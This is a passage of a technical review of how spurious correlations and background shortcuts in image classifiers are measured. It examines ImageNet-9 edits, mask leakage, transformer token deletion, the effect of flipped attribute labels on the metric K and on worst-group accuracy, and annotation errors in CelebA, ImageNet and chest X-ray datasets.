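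Wang and colleagues measure bias on unaltered photographs, so they need no fillers. They score each image by how strongly it activates neurons that respond to spurious cues, such as the water around otters, and compare accuracy on the highest- and lowest-scoring images of the same class. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-scoring images overall. However, otters on land may differ from otters in water in more than the background, which weakens the comparison. In some classes the high-scoring images were harder, often because they had wrong labels or showed several objects.

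### ImageNet-9 and the cost of cutting and pasting

The ImageNet-9 dataset lets researchers estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from the editing. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, wheeled vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The ImageNetBG benchmark uses unedited photographs from the same classes, and Bell and colleagues report a K of −0.01 for it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues then made seven edited versions of their dataset.

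| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of a background strip | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

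The boxes came from ImageNet's annotations and the silhouettes from GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues checked the test images by hand and removed those where the cut-out had kept a lot of background or missed the object.

Mixed-Same is the control. Its images have the same rough edges and leftover traces as those in Mixed-Rand, but their backgrounds still suit the class. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance as the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which they call the BG-gap. These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes:

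| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| BG-gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The nine-class network seems to have relied more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. Comparing only the original images with Mixed-Rand would miss this difference, because the two networks lost similar amounts, 20.7 and 19.9 points. In the control, where the new background suited the class, the nine-class network lost only 6.4 points, while the ImageNet network still lost 13.9. The nine-class network also did far better on background-only images.

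The BG-gap can still understate how much a network relies on the background. The bird class covers 52 kinds of bird, so in Mixed-Same a pelican may end up in a forest. If a network misclassifies it because it learned to link pelicans with the sea, that error counts as an editing effect. This matters more for the ImageNet network, which had to learn individual species. Part of its 13.9 points may therefore be real reliance on the background that the BG-gap leaves out.

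Another result from the same study is probably biased in the opposite direction. Xiao and colleagues estimate that networks trained on the original images need the background to classify about 35% of them. They count an image if the network gets the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong. This calculation has no Mixed-Same control, so an error caused by a ragged edge also counts as a need for the background.

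Networks trained only on backgrounds (Only-BG-B, Only-BG-T or No-FG) reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy on the matching test images and did similarly well on the originals, whereas guessing would give 11%. Backgrounds therefore contain information that helps identify the object, but a network trained on whole photographs may not use it.

### Holes that reveal the object

In a No-FG image of a bird, a black area of the same shape replaces the bird. A network that classifies the image correctly may have recognised this silhouette and ignored the background. In that case, attributing the result to the background would be a false positive. Mask leakage occurs when the shape of the removed area contains information about the class, as it does here.

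A box hides an object's outline but still shows its size and whether it was tall or wide. To estimate how much this information helps a classifier, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained on Only-FG, where the background is always black, on background-only images. The network had no scenery to learn from, so it should have scored about 11%, but it scored about 23%. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the scenery is uninformative, scored about 15%.

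They plausibly attribute the excess to the size of the box, but they cleaned only the test images by hand. Badly cut objects in the Only-FG training set may therefore have kept some background that the network could learn. A silhouette must reveal at least as much as a bounding box, because the silhouette determines the box.

The leak is too small to explain the nine-class network's 43.6% accuracy on Only-BG-T unless that network is much better at inferring the class from the boxes. Still, an auditor who found 23% accuracy on images without objects might well report a background shortcut in a network that could not have learned one.

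Filling the hole more realistically can bring back the kind of object that was removed. Xiao and colleagues decided against inpainting, in which a trained network generates the missing part of a picture. A network that has learned that flowers often have insects on them might fill an insect-shaped hole in a flower with a new insect.

Retraining on masked images, the remedy for missingness bias, can increase mask leakage. Jain and colleagues retrained with black squares in random places, which contained no information about the class. If the holes follow the objects instead, the network can learn to predict the class from the holes. An auditor can check for leakage by training a classifier on the black-and-white masks alone and testing whether it does better than guessing on new masks.

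### Deleting patches from a transformer

With a vision transformer, the tester can remove parts of an image without using a filler. The transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. It can process any number of tokens, so the tester can delete those for the unwanted patches. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, without retraining it, its answers stayed spread over the classes, and those that changed usually remained related to the object.

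Deleting tokens greatly reduces missingness bias, but mask leakage is still possible. The remaining tokens include their positions, so the gap still shows the rough outline of what the tester removed. Patches are also coarse, so one at the edge of a bird contains both bird and background, and the tester must either keep some background or remove part of the bird.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned token deletion into a shortcut test. Their transformers divide an image into 196 patches. If ŷ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability after deleting patch k, the influence of the patch is

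Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

The test then compares patches outside the object's bounding box with patches inside it:

A-TSI = mean Δ outside / mean Δ inside

M-TSI = largest Δ outside / largest Δ inside

A score above 1 counts as a sign of a spurious correlation. M-TSI identified photographs whose most influential patch lay on a watermark.

Large boxes can cause false negatives because everything inside a box counts as the object. The sea in the corners of a pelican's box counts as pelican, so a model that relies on the sea can still get a low score. In 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the box covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. Kang and colleagues left those images out, but a box of 150 patches has the same problem.

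They also compared boxes with exact outlines on 12,419 images. The scores mostly differed by less than 0.05, with larger differences for diagonal or thin objects, which fill little of their boxes.

M-TSI is more prone to false positives when the object's box is small. If patch influences were random and unrelated to the object, the most influential of the 196 patches would lie outside a 20-patch box 90% of the time, but outside a 160-patch box only 18% of the time. Kang and colleagues found higher M-TSI for smaller objects and conclude that the score detects spurious correlations better in those cases, but chance may explain part of the pattern.

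Some high scores also reflect what the class means. The space bar had an average M-TSI of 4.99 in one model, even among correctly classified images. The rest of the keyboard lies outside the box, and a person would also use it to recognize the space bar.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the scores against known shortcuts. They compared the scores with a test that adds noise inside or outside the object, using 4,375 images from 20 classes. The two tests agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the model and the score. That may be little better than chance, since the tests would agree on 68% of the images if each independently flagged 20% of them.

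Deleting one patch at a time is also a poor way to detect reliance on a large background. If a lake fills 100 patches, deleting one leaves 99 of the same water, so the prediction hardly changes and every patch gets a low influence score. The test is therefore better suited to watermarks than to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, where a model could depend entirely on the water and still get a low score.

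## Randomly flipped attribute labels

A flipped attribute label changes only the record attached to an image, so a gull photographed over the sea now counts as a gull on land. In the simplest model of such errors, every label flips with the same probability p, whatever the class and however clear the picture. The ERM model keeps its shortcut, so a test that stops finding it has given a false negative. (Flips of the *class* labels, the subject of *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), are a different disturbance, because they change what the model learns.)

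Bell and colleagues randomly flipped a proportion of the annotations in Waterbirds and recalculated K. As the proportion rose, K became less able to detect the spurious correlation. The same happened when GroupDRO replaced the reweighted model. The paper again shows these results only as curves, without a table, so the size of the effect is unclear.

They don't state whether they also flipped the annotations of the test images. K uses attribute labels both to weight the training images and to pick out the worst test group. Flips in the training set make the reweighted model worse, while flips in the test set put the wrong images into the group on which K compares the two models. Both lower K, so anyone applying the curve to another dataset would need to know whether it includes both effects.

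### Flipping and replacing labels

Flipping every background label in Waterbirds, so that "water" becomes "land" and "land" becomes "water", swaps the names of the four groups but leaves the same images together. Each image's weight depends on the size of its group, not its name, so the reweighted model and K stay the same. For the same reason, flipping 90% of the labels does no more damage to K than flipping 10%. The labels are useless at p = 50%, when "water" is equally likely to be right or wrong.

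In random replacement, the experimenter instead discards a share r of the labels and draws new ones by tossing a coin. Half of the new labels are right by chance, so p = r/2, and replacing all the labels gives p = 50%. Labels with "100% noise" therefore carry no information if they were replaced, but all the original information if they were flipped, because flipping every label only swaps the two names.

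Bell and colleagues say they flip attribute labels, but they also say that 100% noise is equivalent to having no attribute information, which is true only if labels are replaced with random ones. A noise level of 20% in their experiment could therefore mean a p of 20% or of 10%. In the noise model of Stromberg and colleagues, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the attribute's other values. The labels of an attribute with k values therefore hold no information at p = (k − 1)/k, which is 83% for the six settings in NICO++.

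The benchmark version of ImageNetBG has no background labels, so its published K was calculated without any attribute information. The training methods use the class labels instead, so the reweighted model could presumably differ from the ERM model only through class weights, and K was −0.01. But the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the same nine classes did rely on backgrounds, which a K calculated without background labels would not detect.

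### Phi, mutual information and minority purity

The effect on phi is easy to derive. Let the attribute A be +1 for water and −1 for land. An image keeps its value with probability 1 − p and gets the opposite value with probability p, so its average recorded value is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The flips ignore the class, so the covariance between class and attribute shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p. If half the images show water, the flips leave the variance of the attribute unchanged, and

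φ after flips = (1 − 2p) · φ

In the simplified Waterbirds with 95% agreement, phi falls from 0.90 to 0.81 at p = 5%. An auditor would still call that a very strong association and might conclude that getting 5% of the labels wrong does little harm.

The minority groups fare much worse. Minority purity is the share of images annotated as a minority group that belong to it. If a fraction m of a class has the unusual background, then

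purity = m(1 − p) / [ m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p ]

The numerator counts the minority images that keep their correct label. The second term in the denominator counts the majority images that a flip has moved into the minority group. Because the majority is so large, a small share of it can outnumber the whole minority. Purity falls to 50% when the flip rate p equals the minority share m, which means flipping only 5% of the labels if the minority is 5% of the images.

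| Flip probability | Phi | Mutual information (bits) | Minority purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5% |

Mutual information falls too, which conflicts with a claim by Bell and colleagues that it cannot account for attribute noise or for noise on the background and the bird. The claim is right for pixel noise, but not for mutual information computed from flipped labels. A flipped label depends on the class only through the true attribute, so it can't contain more information about the class than the true attribute does, and at p = 50% it contains none. Mutual information would stay constant only if it were calculated from the original labels, which an auditor with noisy annotations doesn't have.

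The claim makes more sense if it means that mutual information doesn't measure how difficult the task is. The flips don't weaken the shortcut in the images, so a lower mutual information value is misleading, but K has the same fault.

The real Waterbirds training set behaves much like the simplified one. At p = 5%, its phi falls from 0.87 to 0.76 and its mutual information from 0.54 to 0.41 bits. Phi loses slightly more than the factor 1 − 2p predicts, because only 26% of the images show water and the flips raise the share labelled "water" to 28%, which increases the variance. These are the expected group counts:

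| Annotated group | Correct | Wrong | Purity | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,323 | 9 | 99.7% | 1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 175 | 175 | 50% | 13.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 53 | 53 | 50% | 45.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,004 | 3 | 99.7% | 4.8 |

The group labeled as waterbirds on land has grown from 56 images to about 106, but about half of them show waterbirds on water. The number of mislabeled images varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven. Someone who looked only at the counts might think the dataset had more minority images than before.

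Flipped labels also make accuracy gaps between groups look smaller. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues classified 95% of waterbirds on water correctly and 60% of those on land. If the test set were as skewed as the training set and 5% of its background labels were flipped, the group labeled "waterbirds on land" would be an even mixture of the two true groups. Its accuracy would be about 77%, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to about 17. The real Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so flipping a fraction p of the labels only multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p, which reduces it to 31.5 points when p is 5%.

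### Why K shrinks

Reweighting gives each *annotated* group a quarter of the total loss. With correct labels, the true waterbirds on land get 25%. At p = 5%, their share falls to 12.6%, including a small contribution from the three mislabeled as waterbirds on water. The other half of the quarter for annotated waterbirds on land goes to waterbirds on water that were mislabeled, and their weight rises from 4.5 to 45.2. Those images reward the model for linking water with waterbirds, the link that reweighting should weaken.

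The simplified calculation from the discussion of pixel noise, with odds of 20 to 1 from the bird's pixels, shows how flipped attribute labels affect K. The ERM model's probability for the correct label stays at 0.24 regardless of the flips. The reweighted model's probability depends on the training weights of true waterbirds on land and true landbirds on land.

| Flip probability in training | True waterbirds on land, share of weighted loss | Probability of correct label, reweighted model | K |
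|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 4.7% | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.51 | 0.75 |

As p rises, the reweighted model becomes more like the ERM model, and K falls. K falls more slowly than purity because, when the bird's pixels favour the right answer by 20 to 1, the model needs only a moderate correction for the background. If the pixels favour "waterbird" by only 5 to 1, K drops from 2.42 to 1.53 at p = 20%. Real networks don't combine evidence perfectly and can memorise the few true minority images, so the actual drop in K could be larger or smaller.

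In the last row, K is still 0.75 even though the attribute labels hold no information, because the classes are unequal in size. At p = 50%, each class splits into two annotated groups of equal size with the same mixture of backgrounds, so the group weights become class weights. The reweighted model still weights a waterbird 3.3 times as heavily as a landbird, and this alone helps it classify waterbirds on land. K reaches zero under full noise only if the classes are equal in size.

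K therefore also understates the damage from flips. If the ERM model in the denominator had class weights too, K would start at 0.62 and fall to 0.53, 0.44 and 0.27 at 5%, 10% and 20% of flips, and then to zero. At p = 20%, the ordinary K has fallen by a quarter, while the part that comes from the background has fallen by more than half. An auditor with uninformative labels could still get a K of 0.75 and mistake it for evidence about the background.

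Flipped test labels reduce K further. The Waterbirds test set has as many waterbirds on water as on land, so at p = 20%, a fifth of the images labeled as waterbirds on land show waterbirds on water, on which the two models hardly differ. This lowers K by about another fifth, from 1.02 to 0.82. If the test set were as skewed as the training set, half of the images labeled as waterbirds on land would show water instead at p = 5%, which would cut K from 1.28 to about 0.64. Ordinary datasets usually have the same skew in their test and training images, so errors in their test labels may matter more than errors in their training labels.

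### A theorem about noisy group labels

Stromberg and colleagues prove a related result for worst-group accuracy in last-layer retraining, the approach behind DFR. Two common ways to balance the groups are downsampling and upweighting. Downsampling removes images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, while upweighting keeps every image and uses the same group weights as K. With unlimited data, the two methods have the same solution because both make every group count equally.

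Let π₀ be the true share of all images in each of the two minority groups. After flips, the share of images annotated as each minority group is

π̃ = (1 − p)π₀ + p(½ − π₀)

This rises towards ¼ as p approaches 50%, so the groups look balanced and the methods correct less and less. The true share of each minority group after balancing by the noisy labels is

π′ = (1 − p)π₀ / (4π̃) + pπ₀ / (4(½ − π̃))

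The first term comes from minority images that keep their correct label, and the second from those now annotated as the majority. For π₀ = 2.5% and p = 5%, π̃ is 4.75% and π′ is 12.5% + 0.07%, or about 12.6%. The Waterbirds counts gave the same share because there, too, the minority groups make up 5% of each class. At p = 50%, π′ equals π₀, so balancing has no effect.

The theorem states that, for p between 0 and 50%,

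WGA(ERM) ≤ WGA(downsampling) = WGA(upweighting)

and that the worst-group accuracy of both methods falls steadily with p until it equals that of ERM at p = 50%. If the groups were equal from the start (π₀ = ¼), all three are the same for every p. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The two classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups.
- The features of each group scatter symmetrically around the group's mean, with the same spread in all four groups. Bell-shaped distributions satisfy this.
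- Changing the class shifts the mean by the same amount on either background, so the four means form a parallelogram.
- The direction that separates the classes and the direction that separates the backgrounds are orthogonal, once the spread of the features is taken as the unit of distance.
- The classifier is linear, minimises squared error and has unlimited data.

Under these assumptions there is an exact formula. Let d be the distance between the classes and s the distance between the backgrounds, both in standard deviations. The classifier relies on the background with a relative strength of

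c = (1 − 4π′) / (1 + 2π′(1 − 2π′)s²)

and its worst-group accuracy is

WGA = Φ( (d² − c·s²) / (2√(d² + c²s²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the features, for example the normal one. (Some lines of the published proof have d + c·s in place of the square root, but the derivation leads to the square root.) With balanced groups, c is zero and the classifier ignores the background. As flips reduce π′, c grows.

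For normal distributions with d = s = 3 and minority groups of 2.5% each, worst-group accuracy is 93% with correct labels, 89% at p = 5%, 84% at 10%, 77% at 20% and 68% at 50%, where it equals that of ERM. Flipping the first 5% of labels lowers accuracy by almost five points, about a fifth of the gain from balancing.

The theorem concerns accuracy, while K compares probabilities, and the networks used to compute K have all their layers trained with a different loss. But in both cases, balancing by impure groups leaves the true groups unbalanced. The assumption of equal class sizes matters most in practice, because when classes differ in size, balancing by group still reweights the classes even under full noise.

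### Experiments with flipped labels

Stromberg and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on each image dataset and BERT on the text dataset MultiNLI. They then retrained the last layer on half of the validation data, with attribute labels flipped at rates of up to 20%. They used the other half, with correct labels, to choose the strength of the regularisation. Someone who had only noisy labels couldn't do this and would probably get worse results. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for upweighting, averaged over repeated flips. The last two columns show methods that don't use attribute labels.

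| Dataset | p = 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Class weights only | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| CelebA | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 | 44.3 |
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 87.4 |
| MultiNLI | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The results on MultiNLI come closest to the theorem's prediction. Flipping 5% of the attribute labels removed more than half of the gain from group weighting, and flipping 10% removed almost all of it. Class weighting made no difference on this dataset, so the end point is the same as with no weights.

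In CelebA, where the classes are unequal, worst-group accuracy had fallen by 7.4 points at p = 20%. That is only 18% of the gap between the model with correct gender labels and the model with no weights, but 60% of the gap between the model with correct gender labels and the model with class weights, whose accuracy the results should approach as more labels are flipped. Class weights alone raised worst-group accuracy from 44.3% to 73.9%, while correct gender labels added only 12 points more. A K calculated for CelebA with useless gender labels would therefore probably still be well above zero.

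*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) supports the point about class weights. Averaged over four datasets, retraining the last layer with balanced classes achieved 94% of the performance of DFR, which also balances the attribute. Retraining without balanced classes achieved 76%.

The CelebA figures rest on few images. The worst group appears to be the 180 blond men in the test set, since accuracies of 86.1% and 73.9% correspond to 155 and 133 correct images out of 180. The retraining half of the validation set had only about 90 blond men, compared with over 1,400 blond women. With flips at p = 5%, only about 55% of the images annotated as blond men would actually show blond men, and at p = 20% only about 20% would. Accuracy barely changed between p = 5% and p = 10% and then dropped again, so the shape of the decline is uncertain. Downsampling gave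 a similar decline, from 86.1% to 78.8%, with about twice the standard deviation at p = 20%.

On the coloured digits, flips at p = 20% lowered worst-group accuracy by only two points, but that was about 60% of what weighting had gained. The gain was just 3.4 points because the worst group reached 91.8% even without weights. This version of the digits evidently leaves out the deliberately wrong class labels, since the accuracies are far above the 75% ceiling those labels would impose.

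Results on Waterbirds barely changed because Stromberg and colleagues retrained on validation images, whose backgrounds are balanced. With π₀ = ¼, the formula for π̃ gives ¼ for every p, so flips exchange equal numbers of images between the groups and the weights stay the same. Those images also had no link between class and background to correct, which is why class weights did as well as group weights. The flat line therefore doesn't show that K is robust to flips on Waterbirds, because K weights the skewed *training* images.

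### Errors that are not random

Imperfect group labels can still be useful, depending on which images are mislabeled. In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the 1% to 33% of images that had group labels, used it to predict the missing labels, and then used the predictions in GroupDRO. On four image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy approached that of GroupDRO with every group label known.

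The predicted labels must have contained errors, but Sohoni and colleagues trained the network to recognise every group well, including the rare ones. This could explain the apparent conflict with the experiments on flips, because purity depends mostly on how many majority images end up in the minority group. If a predictor mislabelled 5% of the minority images in the simplified Waterbirds but only 0.5% of the majority images, purity would be 91%, compared with 50% when both rates are 5%.

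In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) evaluated repair methods both with true group labels and with automatic labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps to find images that a model handles in the same way. They report that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the group sizes were very unequal. A given error rate also lowers purity most when group sizes are very unequal.

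On average, random flips can only weaken an association between class and attribute, not create one. Errors that depend on the class can do either.

### What flips would do to OSCAR

Achara and colleagues did not test OSCAR with wrong attribute labels. Their appendices vary the attribution method, the network, the random seed and the way of combining ranks, but always use the attribute labels as given. Flipped labels would affect the baseline and attribute models, because the researchers use attribute labels to balance the baseline's training set and to train the attribute model. The test model is already trained, and computing the attribution maps requires no attribute labels.

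The attribute model is probably the more robust of the two. For any p below 50%, the true gender is still the most likely label for a face, so a network trained on enough images should still learn to recognise gender, but with less confidence. Lower confidence alone need not matter, because OSCAR uses only the ranking of the regions within each image, and Achara and colleagues prove that applying the same increasing function to every score leaves that ranking unchanged. In the brain scans, the attribute model identified sex correctly for only 79.3% of the test subjects, yet ρ was still 0.89. However, a network that memorised the wrong labels might rely on irrelevant regions, making its map unreliable.

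The baseline is more vulnerable, because using noisy labels to assemble a balanced set amounts to downsampling by those labels. CelebA's training images include 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Achara and colleagues wanted 2,500 images in each group of the baseline's training set but could find only 1,374 blond men. With 5% of the gender labels flipped, they would have found about 2,460 "blond men", nearly enough, but some 1,140 of these would have been women. Men would then make up only 27% of the blond people in the set, compared with 35% in the set they used. With 20% flipped, the share would be about 10%, even though the annotated groups would be exactly equal in size.

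A baseline trained on such images would learn part of the gender shortcut and use some of the same image regions as the test model. Controlling for this baseline would remove part of the evidence for the shortcut. ρ should therefore fall as p rises, giving false negatives, as with K. At p = 50%, the attribute model would have nothing to learn either, so ρ would be uninformative.

The attribute model's accuracy is only an ambiguous warning of flipped labels. When a fraction p of the test labels are flipped, a network that recognised gender perfectly would score only 1 − p. A score of 79% could therefore come from a mediocre network with correct labels or from an excellent network with a fifth of the labels wrong.

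## Annotation errors in real datasets

Random flips are easy to simulate because every label has the same chance of being wrong. Real annotators make more mistakes on some attribute values and images than on others, and an image's class can influence which attribute value they record. An auditor who knows that 3% of the labels are wrong therefore can't tell from that rate alone how much the errors will distort a shortcut test.

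### Face attributes in CelebA

CelebA's gender label records how a person looked to an annotator. A professional labelling company supplied the labels, and *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes that there is little documentation of who assigned them or how the annotators settled ambiguous cases.

For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 40 attributes in 1,000 CelebA images. The two disagreed about gender in 23 images and about blond hair in 101. The usual benchmark uses blond hair as the class and gender as the suspected shortcut, so people find it harder to agree on the class than on the shortcut.

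The researchers then checked CelebA's own labels for the 12 attributes on which the two people had agreed at least 95% of the time. Blond hair did not qualify. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Wrong when recorded as present | Wrong when recorded as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.41% |
| Necktie | 30.0% | 0.97% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.78% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.43% |

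(The necktie figure may be unfair to CelebA, because the checkers saw only cropped faces.)

These figures give the chance that a recorded value is wrong, whereas a flip probability is the chance that a true value is recorded wrongly. In a sample of duplicate faces from the same study, about 3% of images were labeled "bald". At that rate, the 43.4% error rate among "bald" labels means that only about 1.3% of people with hair were recorded as bald. The 0.41% error rate among the remaining labels means that about 19% of bald people were recorded as having hair, although this estimate rests on four images.

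For gender, the same conversion gives a flip probability of about 3% for women and less than 0.3% for men. Even rates this low could badly contaminate the minority group. If annotators took 3% of blond women for men, about 700 of the 1,387 recorded blond men in CelebA's training set would be women, leaving the minority group about 50% pure. If instead the overall error rate of 4.2% held among the recorded blond men, only 58 would be women, and purity would be 96%. The 50% figure is probably too pessimistic, since blond hair may make an annotator more likely to record "female". But Wu and colleagues don't break the errors down by hair colour, so we can't tell where purity lies between 50% and 96%.

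The duplicates also suggest that the errors are not random. CelebA contains at least 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of a face. If errors occurred independently in each image at the audited rates, the gender labels should differ in more than 150 pairs, but they differ in only 12. Either annotators mislabel the same faces every time, or the company labelled gender once per person.

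### Errors in class labels

Waterbirds has unusually few annotation errors. Its background labels are correct by construction, provided that each scene is in the right Places category. The birds' species labels contain errors, and *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used a corrected version. The correction left 119 images whose bird belonged to none of the dataset's species, about 1% of the 11,788 images that Waterbirds uses. Many other species errors don't affect the Waterbirds labels, because a gull mistaken for another species of gull is still labeled a waterbird.

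ImageNet also contains errors in which similar-looking animals are confused. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that the labels are wrong for 15.5% of images in wildlife classes that name a single species and 9.2% in broader ones. In the "crane" class, 22% of the images show other birds, such as herons and egrets. Mislabeled images can also share a background. In another class, nearly all of 48 photographs show domestic ferrets inside houses, although the class is for a different species. A test might correctly find that a model associates that class with indoor scenes, but the association would come from photographs of the wrong animal.

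Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) carried out the most detailed study of human labelling errors, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid online workers to relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes respectively, and compared the new labels with the originals.

| Label set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% |
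| CIFAR-10, one worker | about 18% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong answer chosen whenever any of the three gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% |

One 40% figure comes from deliberately choosing wrong answers, and the other from asking people to pick among 100 classes for images of 32 × 32 pixels, so neither is a typical error rate for an attribute such as land or water. The pattern of errors is more relevant. Workers confused trucks with cars far more often than with animals, and they mixed up snakes and worms in about 20% of those images. Wei and colleagues also found that the chance of an error depends on the individual image, even within one class.

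Such errors can distort tests for harm, because models and annotators tend to make mistakes on the same images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that classifiers often get wrong. Human checks indicated that about 36% of its labels were wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the supposed errors were on images the audit flagged as mislabelled. If the group with the lowest accuracy in a test contained many such images, its low accuracy might have little to do with a shortcut.

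### Devices in chest X-rays

Radiologists' reports are the source of most labels in large X-ray collections, and a report may not mention everything in the image. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, had two people without medical training look for tubes in 1,011 images from PadChest. They compared the results with PadChest's own labels using Cohen's kappa:

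κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes and 0.72 for chest drains, with only moderate agreement on two other types of tube. Kappa doesn't show who was wrong, and like an AUC, it is not an error rate. The disease labels may be worse. In NIH-CXR14, another large X-ray collection, the labels mined from reports agreed at best moderately with three sets of labels that experts made from the images.

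The same two people also labelled chest drains in 3,709 NIH-CXR14 images, all recorded as showing a collapsed lung. These labels seem accurate, since a detector trained on them reached an AUC of 89.6% against a radiologist's labels. For patients without a collapsed lung, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a detector that other researchers had trained on these human labels. That detector had therefore learned only from images recorded as showing a collapsed lung, and the errors in the drain labels depend on the class.

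Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three of them were labelled "no drain" but did contain one. They had picked these images because they looked unusual, so the result is not an error rate. Missed drains in patients without a collapsed lung would make the link between drains and collapsed lungs look too strong. But the labels also show a drain in 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung. That seems high for a device that mainly treats collapsed lungs, so the detector may also have marked drains that aren't there, which would make the link look too weak.

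Other studies obtained their drain labels differently. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students labelled images from CheXpert and discarded those they couldn't agree on, which left cleaner labels but an easier set of images. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) obtained its labels in three steps, each of which can add errors. A program searched one hospital's reports for words such as "chest tube", a network learned to detect drains from the results, and the researchers ran that network on NIH images.

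### Attributes inferred by machine

An auditor can also label a few images by hand and use a pretrained network to infer the labels of the others. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SpurCon* to reduce a model's dependence on shortcuts. They label ten images from each group, extract their features with a pretrained network, and average the features for each attribute value. Every other image gets the attribute value whose average is most similar to its own features. The inferred labels had an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% for any medical device in CheXpert, and 80.9% for a ruler in ISIC 2020, a collection of skin photographs.

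AUC measures only how well the scores rank the images, and producing labels also requires a cut-off. An AUC of 97.3% therefore does not mean that 2.7% of the labels are wrong. If the scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would mislabel about 9% of the images at an AUC of 97.3%, and about 27% at 80.9%. A badly chosen cut-off could mislabel more at the same AUC.

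The AUC also combines all the groups. The supplement to *SpurCon* gives the CheXpert group sizes according to both the dataset's own device labels and the inferred ones:

| Group | Dataset's labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, no device | 17,271 | 17,148 |
| No finding, device | 221 | 344 |
| Collapsed lung, no device | 690 | 307 |
| Collapsed lung, device | 16,018 | 16,401 |

If the dataset's labels are right, the method mislabelled at least 383 (56%) of the 690 patients who had a collapsed lung but no device, and at most 2% of either majority group, so no single flip probability describes both error rates. At least 123 of the 344 images labelled "no finding, device" are wrong, so that group's purity is at most 64%.

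The high AUC on CheXpert is weak evidence that the method detects devices at all. Disease and device coincide so often in these images that predicting devices from the disease label alone would give an AUC of 97.4%. On Waterbirds, the bird's class alone would give an AUC of about 80%, so the method must have used information from the backgrounds to reach the 95.4% that Nadir and colleagues achieved.

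They also used ISIC 2020 to test how well their full method copes with mistakes in the attribute labels. They corrupted either the expert's examples or the inferred labels, always changing the same share in every group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Mistakes | In the expert's examples | In the inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 10% | 64.0 | 60.8 |
| 20% | 58.9 | 54.7 |

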